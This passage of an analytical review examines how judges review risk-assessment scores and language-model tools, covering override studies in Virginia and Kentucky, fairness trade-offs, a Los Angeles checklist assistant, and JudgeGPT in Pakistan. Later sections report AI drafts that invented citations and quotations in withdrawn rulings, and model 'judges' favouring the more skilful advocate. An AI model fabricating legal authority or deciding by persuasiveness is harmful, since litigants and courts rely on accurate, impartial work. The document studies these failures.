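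The other 10 percent of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. With a standard error of 6.1 points, the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show how much better each of them did. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

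The better judges did not override more or less often than the others, and they overrode the algorithm for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked:

- Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little weight to warning signs that court staff had noted in the report.
- Better judges more often ordered treatment for drug problems or counseling, while weaker judges relied more on cash bail.
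- After a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, weaker judges became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.
- In a survey, better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because the "better" group includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, and some of them probably did do worse. Judges' years of experience made no significant difference, perhaps because judges get little feedback on their decisions and none on the people they jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that lay people predicted reoffending considerably less well in experiments where they were not told the right answer after each case. Former police officers were about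 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and no other background mattered.

Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis to test whether other goals, such as preventing violence, could explain the weaker judges' performance. The results were similar when they counted only violent arrests and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. In the cost-weighted version, 91 percent of judges performed worse than the algorithm.

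These findings seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the judge, but the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, including their strict threshold for cash bail. Angelova and colleagues set the threshold to match each judge, and so tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail far too often if its threshold is too strict. The hearings also differed. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and almost never involved a prosecutor. The Dane County judge sometimes heard about a defendant's job and family, and so had more opportunity to learn something the tool did not take into account.

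### Do judges rely too much on the scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi hold that risk tools have had only modest effects on courts. The broadest evidence for this view is a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which pooled 22 observational studies. Risk tools were associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). In a court that used to jail 50 percent of defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean jailing about 39 percent. But Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. For instance, a court may change its bail policy when it introduces a tool, and a before-and-after comparison would then count the policy's effects as the tool's.

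Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite the lack of effect in Dane County, the high rate of overrides, and the declining influence of Virginia's sentencing tool. The Dane County result is weaker support than it appears, because the error rate could stay the same even if judges often over-relied on the tool, as long as it corrected as many mistakes as it caused.

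Researchers can test for over-reliance more directly in a randomized trial by grouping cases by the tool's recommendation. If judges defer to harsh recommendations that are wrong, they should correctly release fewer of the defendants who received harsh recommendations when they see the tool's advice than when they don't. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison and found no significant difference, although splitting an already small sample makes a real effect easier to miss.

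The larger Utah trial gives clearer results. Where the tool recommended against release, correct releases did not fall when judges saw the advice. Where it recommended release, seeing the advice increased releases followed by a new arrest from 1.3 to 2.1 percent of all cases. Measured by outcomes, this is over-reliance, since judges without the advice would have required cash from the additional people released. But releases with no new arrest rose from 12.0 to 15.9 percent, an increase nearly five times as large.

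Judges in the mid-Atlantic city also responded to the tool more than their frequent overrides suggest. At the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points. Defendants just above and just below such a cutoff differ little in risk, so a drop this large suggests that the recommendation itself influenced the judges. The effect remained even though the judges had training in the scoring system and the city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s.

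The laboratory evidence conflicts with the court evidence less than it first appears. In Vaccaro and Waldo's experiments, COMPAS scores shifted people's risk ratings without making their predictions measurably more accurate, much as the scores in Dane County changed decisions without a detectable gain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted better with algorithmic advice than without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm, so they would have done better to follow the advice more often. These results suggest that people are bad at telling which recommendations to follow, but they don't show that people defer blindly to algorithms.

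Most court risk instruments add up points for a handful of facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A judge who sees a score of 4 out of 6 still has to work out what to do about it. A program that writes a persuasive explanation or a complete draft order leaves the judge much less of that work. None of these studies tested such a program with judges deciding real cases.

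## Whether judges' overrides reduce or widen group disparities

Overrides can change who suffers from a court's mistakes even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. A judge who reviews a tool's recommendations may prevent unequal treatment that the tool would have caused, allow it, or introduce unequal treatment of their own.

### How overrides create or close a gap

Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants have identical risk scores, and the tool recommends release for all of them. Judges override the recommendation for 10 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. They release 900 people from the first group and 800 from the second, so the overrides create a gap of ten percentage points in release rates. Neither an audit of the tool alone nor the overall override rate of 15 percent would reveal this gap.

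The judges may have had good reasons. Perhaps more people in the second group had threatened witnesses, which the score leaves out. But they may also have relied on stereotypes, especially if they had little time. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) describes pretrial hearings of two to five minutes in which biases and stereotypes are routine.

Suppose instead that the score is biased. Both groups would behave equally well if released, but police patrol the second group's neighborhoods more heavily, so its members have more arrests for minor offenses. The tool recommends cash bail for 200 people in the first group and 300 in the second. If a judge follows every recommendation, the bail decisions will have the same ten-point gap. The gap disappears if the judge notices that 100 of the 300 recommendations rest on minor arrests and releases those people.

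In both examples, the override rate is ten percentage points higher for the second group. The overrides create a gap in the first example and close one in the second, so a court cannot tell from override rates alone whether its judges are making treatment more equal. It also needs to know whether each override was harsher or more lenient than the recommendation, and whether it was right. If the judge in the second example released 100 of the 300 people at random, release rates would still become equal, but about two-thirds of the people with inflated scores would have to pay cash bail.

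Judges who work without a tool also treat people unequally. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied bail in New York City and traced two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the judges' decisions, after accounting for differences in the risk of misconduct. They found evidence of racial bias and of judges using race as a rough guide to risk. A tool could therefore reduce disparities even if its scores are imperfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the program in Kleinberg and colleagues' bail simulation reduced both racial disparities and crime, but no judge reviewed its decisions.

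### Why judges can disagree about what needs correcting

A judge who wants to correct a biased tool needs some idea of what an unbiased one would do. This is difficult when the groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group would be arrested again if released. A tool then cannot satisfy every measure of equal treatment at once. In this example, it rates 400 people in one group and 200 in the other as high risk:

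| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would be arrested again if released | 400 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 400 | 200 |
| Rated high risk, would be arrested again | 240 | 120 |
| Rated high risk, would not be arrested again | 160 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 160 ÷ 600 = 26.7% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |

In both groups, 60 percent of the people rated high risk would be arrested again, so a high rating is equally predictive in each, a property called predictive parity. But the tool fails equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of people who would be arrested again whom the tool rates high risk) and the same false positive rate (the share of people who would not be arrested again whom it rates high risk). The true positive rate is 60 percent in both groups, but the false positive rate is nearly three times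 as high in the first group as in the second.

The conflict follows from how the rates relate to each other:

false positive rate = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × true positive rate

Here *b* is the base rate and *v* is the share of high ratings that are correct. If *v* and the true positive rate are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool's high ratings are never wrong.

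A judge who wants to equalize the false positive rates has to release 100 of the 160 people in the first group whom the tool wrongly rated as high risk. A judge who has only the rating cannot tell who they are, and would have to release about 250 of the group's 400 high-rated people to reach 100 of them. The other 150 would be arrested again. A second judge, who thinks that people with the same rating should get the same decision, would see those 250 overrides as discrimination against the second group. Both judges would be right by their own measure of fairness, and the warning that the *Loomis* ruling requires, that COMPAS may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, does not specify which measure judges should use.

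Most research on risk tools has used predictive parity to assess fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies in which pretrial tools generally predicted about as well for different racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found worse predictions for defendants of color. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the results might have differed under equalized odds.

The studies of overrides in Virginia and Kentucky mostly compare people with the same score. This is a sensible way to isolate what judges add, but it treats the score as the standard for equal treatment. If a score overstates the risk posed by Black defendants, judges who treat everyone with the same score alike pass that bias on.

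### Sentencing in Virginia

The most detailed study of overrides and group disparities concerns sentencing in Virginia in the early 2000s. In 1994, the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk assessment instrument to select them. Judges across the state began using the instrument in July 2002.

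The instrument covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. It added up points for criminal record, age, gender, employment, marital status and type of offense. If the total fell below a cutoff, the judge's worksheet marked the person as "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", such as probation, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

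Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people with risk scores just below the cutoff, for whom the tool recommended an alternative punishment, with people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter, so the recommendation did influence judges. But judges gave alternative punishments in only 44 percent of the cases in which the tool recommended them, and in 16 percent of the cases in which it did not.

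Second, Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentencing changed after July 2002 for eligible defendants and for people the tool did not cover. The share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison did not fall. Sentences became about 7 percent shorter for the lowest-risk fifth of defendants and about 10 percent longer for the highest-risk fifth, which suggests that judges treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be stricter. Shifting jail and prison time toward riskier people should have reduced reoffending, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years.

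One reason may be that judges disagreed with the tool about young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, more than the 9 points for having served five or more terms in jail or prison. Judges have traditionally considered young people less to blame for their crimes, and they gave alternative punishments to defendants under 23 more often than to older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence.

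The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published study shows how sentences varied with this and other traits among people with the same risk score. The percentages below convert its estimates, which cover people sentenced in the tool's first two years:

| Trait | Sentence compared with others with the same score | Also with the same recommended sentence and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 27% longer | 12% longer |
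| Under 23 | 25% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Female | 17% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter | 7% shorter |
| Unemployed | 4% shorter (not significant) | 7% shorter |

More than half of the difference for Black defendants disappears in the second column, because they more often faced harsher recommended sentences or stricter judges. The remaining 12 percent is harder to explain. Judges might have been using race to predict reoffending, but the gap barely changed when Stevenson and Doleac also controlled for a more elaborate risk prediction that included race. However, that prediction was weak, and judges may have known things about the cases that the records omit. Prosecutors also influenced many of these sentences through plea agreements, so the gap does not measure judges' behavior alone.

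These gaps are between people whom the tool scored alike, so they don't show whether introducing the tool made racial disparities worse. It could have, since white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. This was partly because the score counted employment and marital status. But Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out an increase of up to 12 percent in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

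Among the half of judges whose decisions responded most to the tool, however, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 percent relative to white defendants' after the judges began using it. Part of this increase came from the scores, and part came from judges being more willing to show leniency to high-scoring white defendants than to high-scoring Black defendants. The researchers call the result a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, because these judges may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

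Two studies found that judges' departures from the tool's advice favored white defendants, but they differ on whether this happened among low-risk or high-risk defendants. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 paper found no significant racial difference among low-risk defendants, but a gap of about three percentage points among high-risk ones. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions by Yi-Jen Ho, a professor of management science. Ho found that judges turned down alternative punishments disproportionately often for Black defendants whom the tool rated low risk, and that these defendants' jail terms were a month longer on average than those of similar white defendants.

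### Would following the tool have been fairer?

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if Virginia had made judges follow the recommendations, and the effect on racial disparity depended on how the recommendations were applied. If every low-risk defendant had avoided jail and prison entirely, Black defendants' sentences would have risen by about 18 percent relative to white defendants', because white defendants would have received more of the leniency. If low-risk defendants bound for prison had instead received a year in jail, the estimated increase was about 5 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

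Young defendants would clearly have fared worse if judges had always followed the tool. Its introduction raised the share of defendants under 23 who went to jail or prison by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In the 2019 simulation, full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. Judges' overrides therefore prevented most of this increase, but other departures from the tool favored white defendants over Black ones.

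It is debatable whether the leniency towards young people was a correction. A judge concerned only with preventing crime would consider it a mistake, because young people reoffend more often, while one who thinks a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 35-year-old would consider it just. In the final version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that strict adherence to the algorithm would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

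The tool's influence also faded. The difference in sentences between defendants just above and just below the cutoff was largest in the first two years and mostly indistinguishable from zero after that. The share of low-risk defendants who received alternative punishments fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results. One judge explained, "I also don't go to psychics." The judge had some reason for skepticism, since the tool's accuracy score was only 0.58 and guessing would score 0.5. As judges stop using a tool, any disparities in their unaided decisions return.

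### Bail in Kentucky

Overrides can widen a racial gap even if no individual judge treats Black and white defendants differently, as Kentucky's bail system shows. The state has used risk scores for bail since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version in force from March 2011, which scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points on twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, far more than any other item, and lacking a verified local address of at least a year added two. Judges saw only whether the defendant was rated low risk (0–5), moderate risk (6–13) or high risk (14 or more).

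Just before June 2011, 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases. In June, a new law recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could still require it, and often did. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimated that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points.

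In a separate 2018 study of more than a million Kentucky cases, Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the gains had disappeared by 2016. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for how trends differed across the state. This adjustment matters because judges in some regions had responded to the law much more than judges in others.

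Albright used the change in the law to estimate the recommendation's effect separately for Black and white defendants. In the 2024 version of the study, Black defendants gained less from a lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt the recommendation gave them less political protection if a release went wrong.

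Overrides can produce a racial disparity across a state even when judges in each county treat Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges follow lenient recommendations 70 percent of the time in one county and 40 percent in another, regardless of the defendant's race. If 80 percent of the state's white defendants and 30 percent of its Black defendants appear in the first county, and the rest appear in the second, the recommendation will help 64 percent of white defendants (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40) but only 49 percent of Black defendants (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40).

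To close this gap, the state would have to compare courts and persuade some to follow the recommendation more often. An audit of any one judge's overrides would find nothing wrong, and training judges to recognize their own racial bias would not close it. Some Kentucky judges may also have treated defendants differently by race. The Intercept describes a 2019 finding that judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, but differences between courts could also explain this.

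The racial result deserves some caution because Albright's 2025 version of the paper focuses on the recommendation's overall effect and no longer has a section on race.

### Experiments on race and poverty

Experiments can test whether the same person would respond differently to a score depending on the defendant's race or income, which is hard to tell from court records. But the best-known experiments date from 2019 and used the simple scores of that time.

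In Green and Chen's experiment, *Disparate Interactions*, algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. But it tended to raise participants' risk predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants, and its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. So advice can reduce errors for both groups and still widen a gap between them. However, the participants were not judges and read only short descriptions of the defendants.

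Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave a hypothetical case to 340 judges with criminal sentencing experience. The researchers varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and whether the file included risk assessment information. That information made judges less likely to jail the affluent defendant but more likely to jail the poor one. The result held after they controlled for the judge's sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

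A risk assessment might lead a judge who might otherwise see poverty as a reason for sympathy to see unemployment or unstable housing as a sign of danger. Stevenson and Doleac similarly suggest that the score may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people. This is particularly troubling for human review because courts rely on the judge to consider the circumstances behind a score.

In the Virginia records, by contrast, unemployed defendants received slightly shorter sentences than employed defendants with the same score. The two findings are compatible because unemployment also raised the score. Judges may have offset only part of that increase, leaving unemployed people worse off than they would have been without the tool. The experiment is stronger evidence that risk information can change how judges treat poor defendants, but it used a single hypothetical case, so it cannot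 show how often this happens in real courts.

### Studies that found no racial effect

Two broader null results weigh against this evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the Dane County trial, which randomized whether the judge saw the scores, the lack of a significant effect on errors held across race and gender. They also cite Lawson and colleagues' systematic review of 21 articles, which found little evidence that risk tools affect racial or ethnic groups differently.

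The trial has the better design, but its 1,891 published cases are few for comparing racial groups. If the cases were split evenly between two groups, the estimated difference in how much the scores changed each group's rate of cash bail would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. For the error rate, the margin would be about 15 points. An uneven split would make both margins larger. The trial could have detected a very large racial effect, but it could easily have missed one of the size that researchers found in Virginia.

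The trial's decisions apparently came from one judge, so it also could not have detected the main cause of the gap in Kentucky, which was that judges in different places responded differently to the same recommendation. And because the trial measured what changed when the judge saw the scores, it would have missed any unequal treatment that was the same with and without them.

Lawson and colleagues' review covers many more courts, but they found few high-quality studies, and combining weak studies does not correct their flaws. Averages can also hide opposite effects. Virginia's statewide figures showed no change in racial disparities, although disparities grew in the courts that used the tool most. If disparities shrank in other courts, a review that looked only at the statewide result would miss both changes.

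## Reviewing drafts, summaries and checklists written by language models

When a language model summarizes evidence or drafts a ruling, it selects the facts, frames the legal issue and supplies the reasons. A risk score leaves all of these tasks to the judge. A reviewer who checks every sentence of the model's text may still miss the most serious problem if it is something the model left out.

Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for three months' rent. The tenant's papers include a text message in which the landlord agreed to accept half the rent while the heating was broken. A model's summary gives the monthly rent, the missed payments and the total correctly, but omits the message. The judge compares each figure with the lease and finds no mistake. The draft ruling then considers only how much rent went unpaid, when the dispute is about whether the landlord agreed to take less. Its reasons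 look sound because they follow from the facts in the summary.

A risk score uses a fixed list of factors, so a judge can find out what kind of information it ignores. A summary has no such list, and the only sure way to find an omission is to read the original documents.

Guidance for courts doesn't always reflect this difficulty. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, describes a framework from the National Center for State Courts that sorts uses of AI by their potential to violate constitutional rights. The framework rates drafting opinions as a moderate risk and pretrial risk assessment as a high one. That makes some sense, because a bail decision can put a person in jail. But an opinion can too, and errors in a draft are probably harder to catch than the framework implies.

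### How the Los Angeles checklist finds its evidence

A checklist should be easier to review than a summary, because each answer can point to the passage that supports it. The audit by Worledge and colleagues shows why the Los Angeles court might want one. The court should have refused 4 percent of the 188 default judgments, for reasons such as a late lawsuit or missing proof that the company owned the debt. Another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. In 32 percent, the company should have corrected errors before the court ruled.

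The court rarely rejects these requests. In a random sample of 92, the auditors found six with a defect that should have blocked the judgment, and the court had granted all six. It handles up to 30,000 requests a year, so it may issue over a thousand wrong judgments annually.

The prototype, called the Default Assistant, works through each question on the checklist as follows:

1. Software converts the scanned filings to text and stores each page separately.
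2. A search retrieves the pages closest in meaning to a query that the researchers wrote for that question.
3. The language model GPT-4.1 picks out the quotations and tables on those pages that bear on the answer.
4. Ordinary software looks for each quotation in the original filing. It discards any that it can't find and replaces the rest with an exact copy.
5. The model receives only these copies, and writes its answer with a short explanation.

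Many AI tools instead write an answer first and look for support afterwards, which makes it easier to attach a citation that doesn't fit. With this tool, the reviewer never sees an invented quotation. The weak point is the search. If it misses the decisive page, the model can't use that page, and a reviewer who relies on the citations won't see it. The researchers report that such failures were rare in the 20 cases they used to develop the tool.

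The checklist also determines which questions the reviewer asks. Its seven requirements do not include whether the defendant ever received the lawsuit. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence, which would add work for reviewers and require changes to the software. The researchers tried to make requirements easy to add and remove, but they accept that building a court's current practice into a program makes that practice harder to change.

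### The trial with law students

To test how well people review the assistant's answers, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training they had designed with one of the court's attorneys. They then randomly split the students into two groups. Each student reviewed 12 cases, for up to ten minutes each. Both groups had the same files and answered the same checklist questions, but only one group saw the assistant's answers and citations.

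Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and spent 25.9 percent less time on it. Both differences were far too large to put down to chance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment was within four years of the lawsuit | 78 | 87 | 88 |
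| Evidence supports the balance owed | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Evidence shows who has owned the debt | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Debtor agreed to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Someone with knowledge of the records swore to them | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Amount requested matches the lawsuit | 90 | 93 | 91 |

Averaged across the seven rows, the students were right 88.4 percent of the time alone and 93.7 percent with the assistant. The assistant alone was right 92.7 percent of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from the assistant's accuracy, and the students' review added only about one point, which could be chance. On the last requirement, the students did worse than if they had accepted every answer the assistant gave.

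The gains were largest where a student would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. The assistant helped less with tracing who had owned the debt, which requires piecing together a series of sales. Six of the reviewed cases had a defect of this kind, and students missed three of them with or without the assistant.

Much of the gain in accuracy benefited the companies, because the assistant made students less likely to reject valid requests. Students correctly accepted 91 percent of the requests that had no blocking defect, up from 82 percent without the assistant. The number of blocking defects they caught rose only from 8 to 9 out of 11. Defendants gained more from the check on amounts, where students caught 17 of 18 excessive requests with the assistant and 11 without it. Companies might benefit less in the court itself, which approves almost all requests and so has few wrongful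 rejections to correct.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on nearly every requirement a few students relied on it too much. The researchers identified this over-reliance by checking how students without the assistant had decided the same case. Students more often gained by accepting a right answer.

The trial may not predict what would happen in the court. Students had up to ten minutes for each case, while the court's attorneys average four. The published times imply that students took about 5.8 minutes per case without the assistant and 4.3 with it, so court staff who reviewed as carefully as the students would be no faster than they are now. Staff under more pressure might save time by checking less. Court staff also have months of experience with these cases, which could make them better at spotting errors or quicker to assume that there are none.

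If time ran out, the website marked unfinished items as satisfied. This was usually correct, since most requirements were satisfied, but it recorded students as having approved items they had not reached. Blocking defects were so rare that one case changes the detection rate by nine percentage points. The answer key is also somewhat uncertain, because it came from a majority vote of three research assistants who did not always agree. Their agreement rate was 88 percent on the date of the last payment, the item where the tool produced its largest gain.

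A session of a few hours also does not show how a clerk reviews answers after seeing hundreds of correct ones. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court that could show this.

The results also may not extend to summaries. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text cut their time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone did not improve their speed or quality. Highlighting keeps the rest of the document in view, so a reader can notice what the software did not highlight.

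### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial of a language model in court gave judges in Pakistan a chatbot that could draft, summarize and answer legal questions. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts have a huge backlog. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) built the chatbot, JudgeGPT, with the country's judicial academy. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, searched about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, and cited the passages it found.

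The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. One group of 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it, including how to check for invented citations. Another 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course. Training judges to use JudgeGPT greatly increased their use of it. Judges who got the six lectures logged in about 56 times more than those without access, while those who got JudgeGPT and the general course logged in only about 10 times more.

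Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In a district with median exposure, where about 20 percent of judges had the tool and its training, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average district's total.

This figure is weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests. Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, and the data end in December 2024, before the two smaller groups had started. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts by the share of their judges who got JudgeGPT in March 2024. That share depends partly on how many judges volunteered, and districts with more volunteers may have been improving anyway. The researchers found no sign of this in the data from before the rollout, but those data cover only three years.

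The estimated effect is also surprisingly large. If the whole gain came from the trained judges, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases, or about eight more a week. Trained judges sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week on average in their first 40 weeks. It is hard to believe that so little use produced so many extra decisions, even though a judge can reuse one good template in many cases.

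JudgeGPT's records show what judges asked it to do. Few other studies of human review have this information. The researchers sorted the prompts by the role the judge gave the tool. Nearly 60 percent asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what the text should conclude and wanted help writing or editing it.

In another fifth, which the researchers call substantive delegation, the judge asked JudgeGPT to decide the outcome, work out the reasoning or write the opinion, with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether a defendant in a smuggling case was entitled to bail.

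Among the 805 judges with classified chats, delegation made up 12.5 percent of the median judge's use. The mean was higher, at 18.1 percent, because some judges delegated far more than most. Judges sent roughly 270,000 prompts in all, and in an estimated 54,000 of them they delegated part of their central task.

Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That conclusion fits most prompts, but not those 54,000. The logs also don't show what judges did with the answers. A judge who asked about bail in the smuggling case may have rejected the advice or copied it into the order.

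### Why fewer appeals do not prove better decisions

The appeal rate appears to have barely changed with exposure to JudgeGPT. Districts averaged about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and at median exposure the rate fell by less than 1 percent, a drop that does not hold up under the strictest statistical corrections. If judges had resolved more cases by copying bad drafts, the losing parties might have appealed more often.

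This result can't show whether drafts anchored the judges' decisions. When a draft leads a judge to rule for the landlord instead of the tenant, it changes who loses without increasing the number of losers. So appeals will rise only if people who lose wrongly are more likely to appeal than other losers. Many people who lose wrongly won't know that the judge used AI, and some can't afford an appeal.

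A persuasive ruling may also discourage appeals even when it is wrong. In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) predicted that judges would use AI to make their opinions more convincing and so defend their legitimacy. A slight fall in appeals would be equally consistent with more convincing opinions and with better decisions. The share of appeals that succeed would be more informative, but the researchers expect to wait several years for that data because Pakistan's appeals courts are slow.

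The researchers also measured the quality of judges' writing by having a language model choose the better opinion in pairs written before and after the training. It chose the later opinion in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 percent for judges without access. The result of one of the study's statistical tests was consistent with the tool having no effect.

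Two experienced Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of pairs without knowing which opinion was which. They agreed with the model 70.6 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent). But the comparisons were between written opinions, and a ruling that never mentions the landlord's text message could still be clear, well organized and soundly reasoned from the facts it gives. A grader would need the tenant's papers to see that it was wrong.

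Researchers could test for anchoring by giving judges the same case file with drafts that reach opposite results. If the judges' decisions followed the drafts, that would show anchoring, which neither appeals nor writing scores can reveal.

### Rulings with invented citations

In publicly known failures of review, judges have usually missed errors in facts that anyone could have looked up. Two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings in 2025 and later acknowledged that their staff had used AI. The R Street Institute reports that the problems included allegations nobody had made, wrong accounts of how earlier cases had ended, and invented quotations. In both courts, the parties pointed out the errors.

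In the Mississippi case, Wingate had issued a preliminary injunction against a 2025 state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. On October 22, 2026, a federal appeals court canceled the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Wingate's orders had also contained made-up quotations and cited a case that does not exist.

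In these cases, staff worked with the AI output before the judge signed, so there were two layers of human review. But a judge reading a clerk's memo would normally look for weak arguments and might not think to check that the cases it cites exist.

Judges' errors can also spread further than lawyers'. Schlegel points out in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* that a court can punish a lawyer for an invented citation and the damage usually ends with that case, but a judge's ruling sets precedent. Other courts may rely on it before anyone notices the mistake.

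A similar incident in Quebec led its courts to restrict how judges may use AI. In March 2026, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a judge's decision cited invented cases. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes the guidelines that the province's courts then adopted together. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyze facts, assess evidence, decide the outcome or draft reasons. Rio de Janeiro's manual, by contrast, allows AI at practically every stage.

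Quebec's rule addresses the right problem, because a model that only polishes a judge's text has less influence on which facts are included and how the issue is framed. But the rule is hard to enforce, because the guidelines don't require judges to disclose AI use, and Lee notes that the only reliable sign of it is a false citation. A judge could break the rule by using an AI-written draft whose citations are all real, and the parties would probably never know.

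Lee also argues that a judgment written with AI would probably fail a test that the Supreme Court of Canada set in a case where the trial judge had copied large parts of one side's written arguments. The court held that copying doesn't automatically invalidate a judgment. The losing party must show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge did not consider the issues independently. This may be harder to show with AI than Lee suggests. In the copying case, lawyers could compare the judgment with the other side's arguments, but a party who suspects that a judge copied from a chatbot doesn't have the chatbot's output.

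Invented citations are a poor guide to how often review fails, because opposing lawyers look cases up and find them. If a draft cites only real cases but leaves out the tenant's best evidence, the tenant may notice the omission but can't tell whether the judge rejected the evidence or never saw it.

### Models can favor the better advocate

Drafts may also depend on how well each side argued. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, observe that a good judge must be open to persuasion, since hearing the parties would otherwise be pointless, but must not simply side with the more skillful lawyer. They tested how models respond to persuasion using 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each appeal had at least one dissenting judge, which suggests that either answer was defensible.

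The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* describes an experiment in which language models of varying ability wrote arguments for each side. Another model, acting as the judge, received the facts and the competing arguments and chose a winner. The stronger advocates won between 58 and 71 percent of cases on average across 20 model configurations, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the quality of the advocacy had made no difference. In the most unequal contests, the stronger advocate won more than 90 percent of the time.

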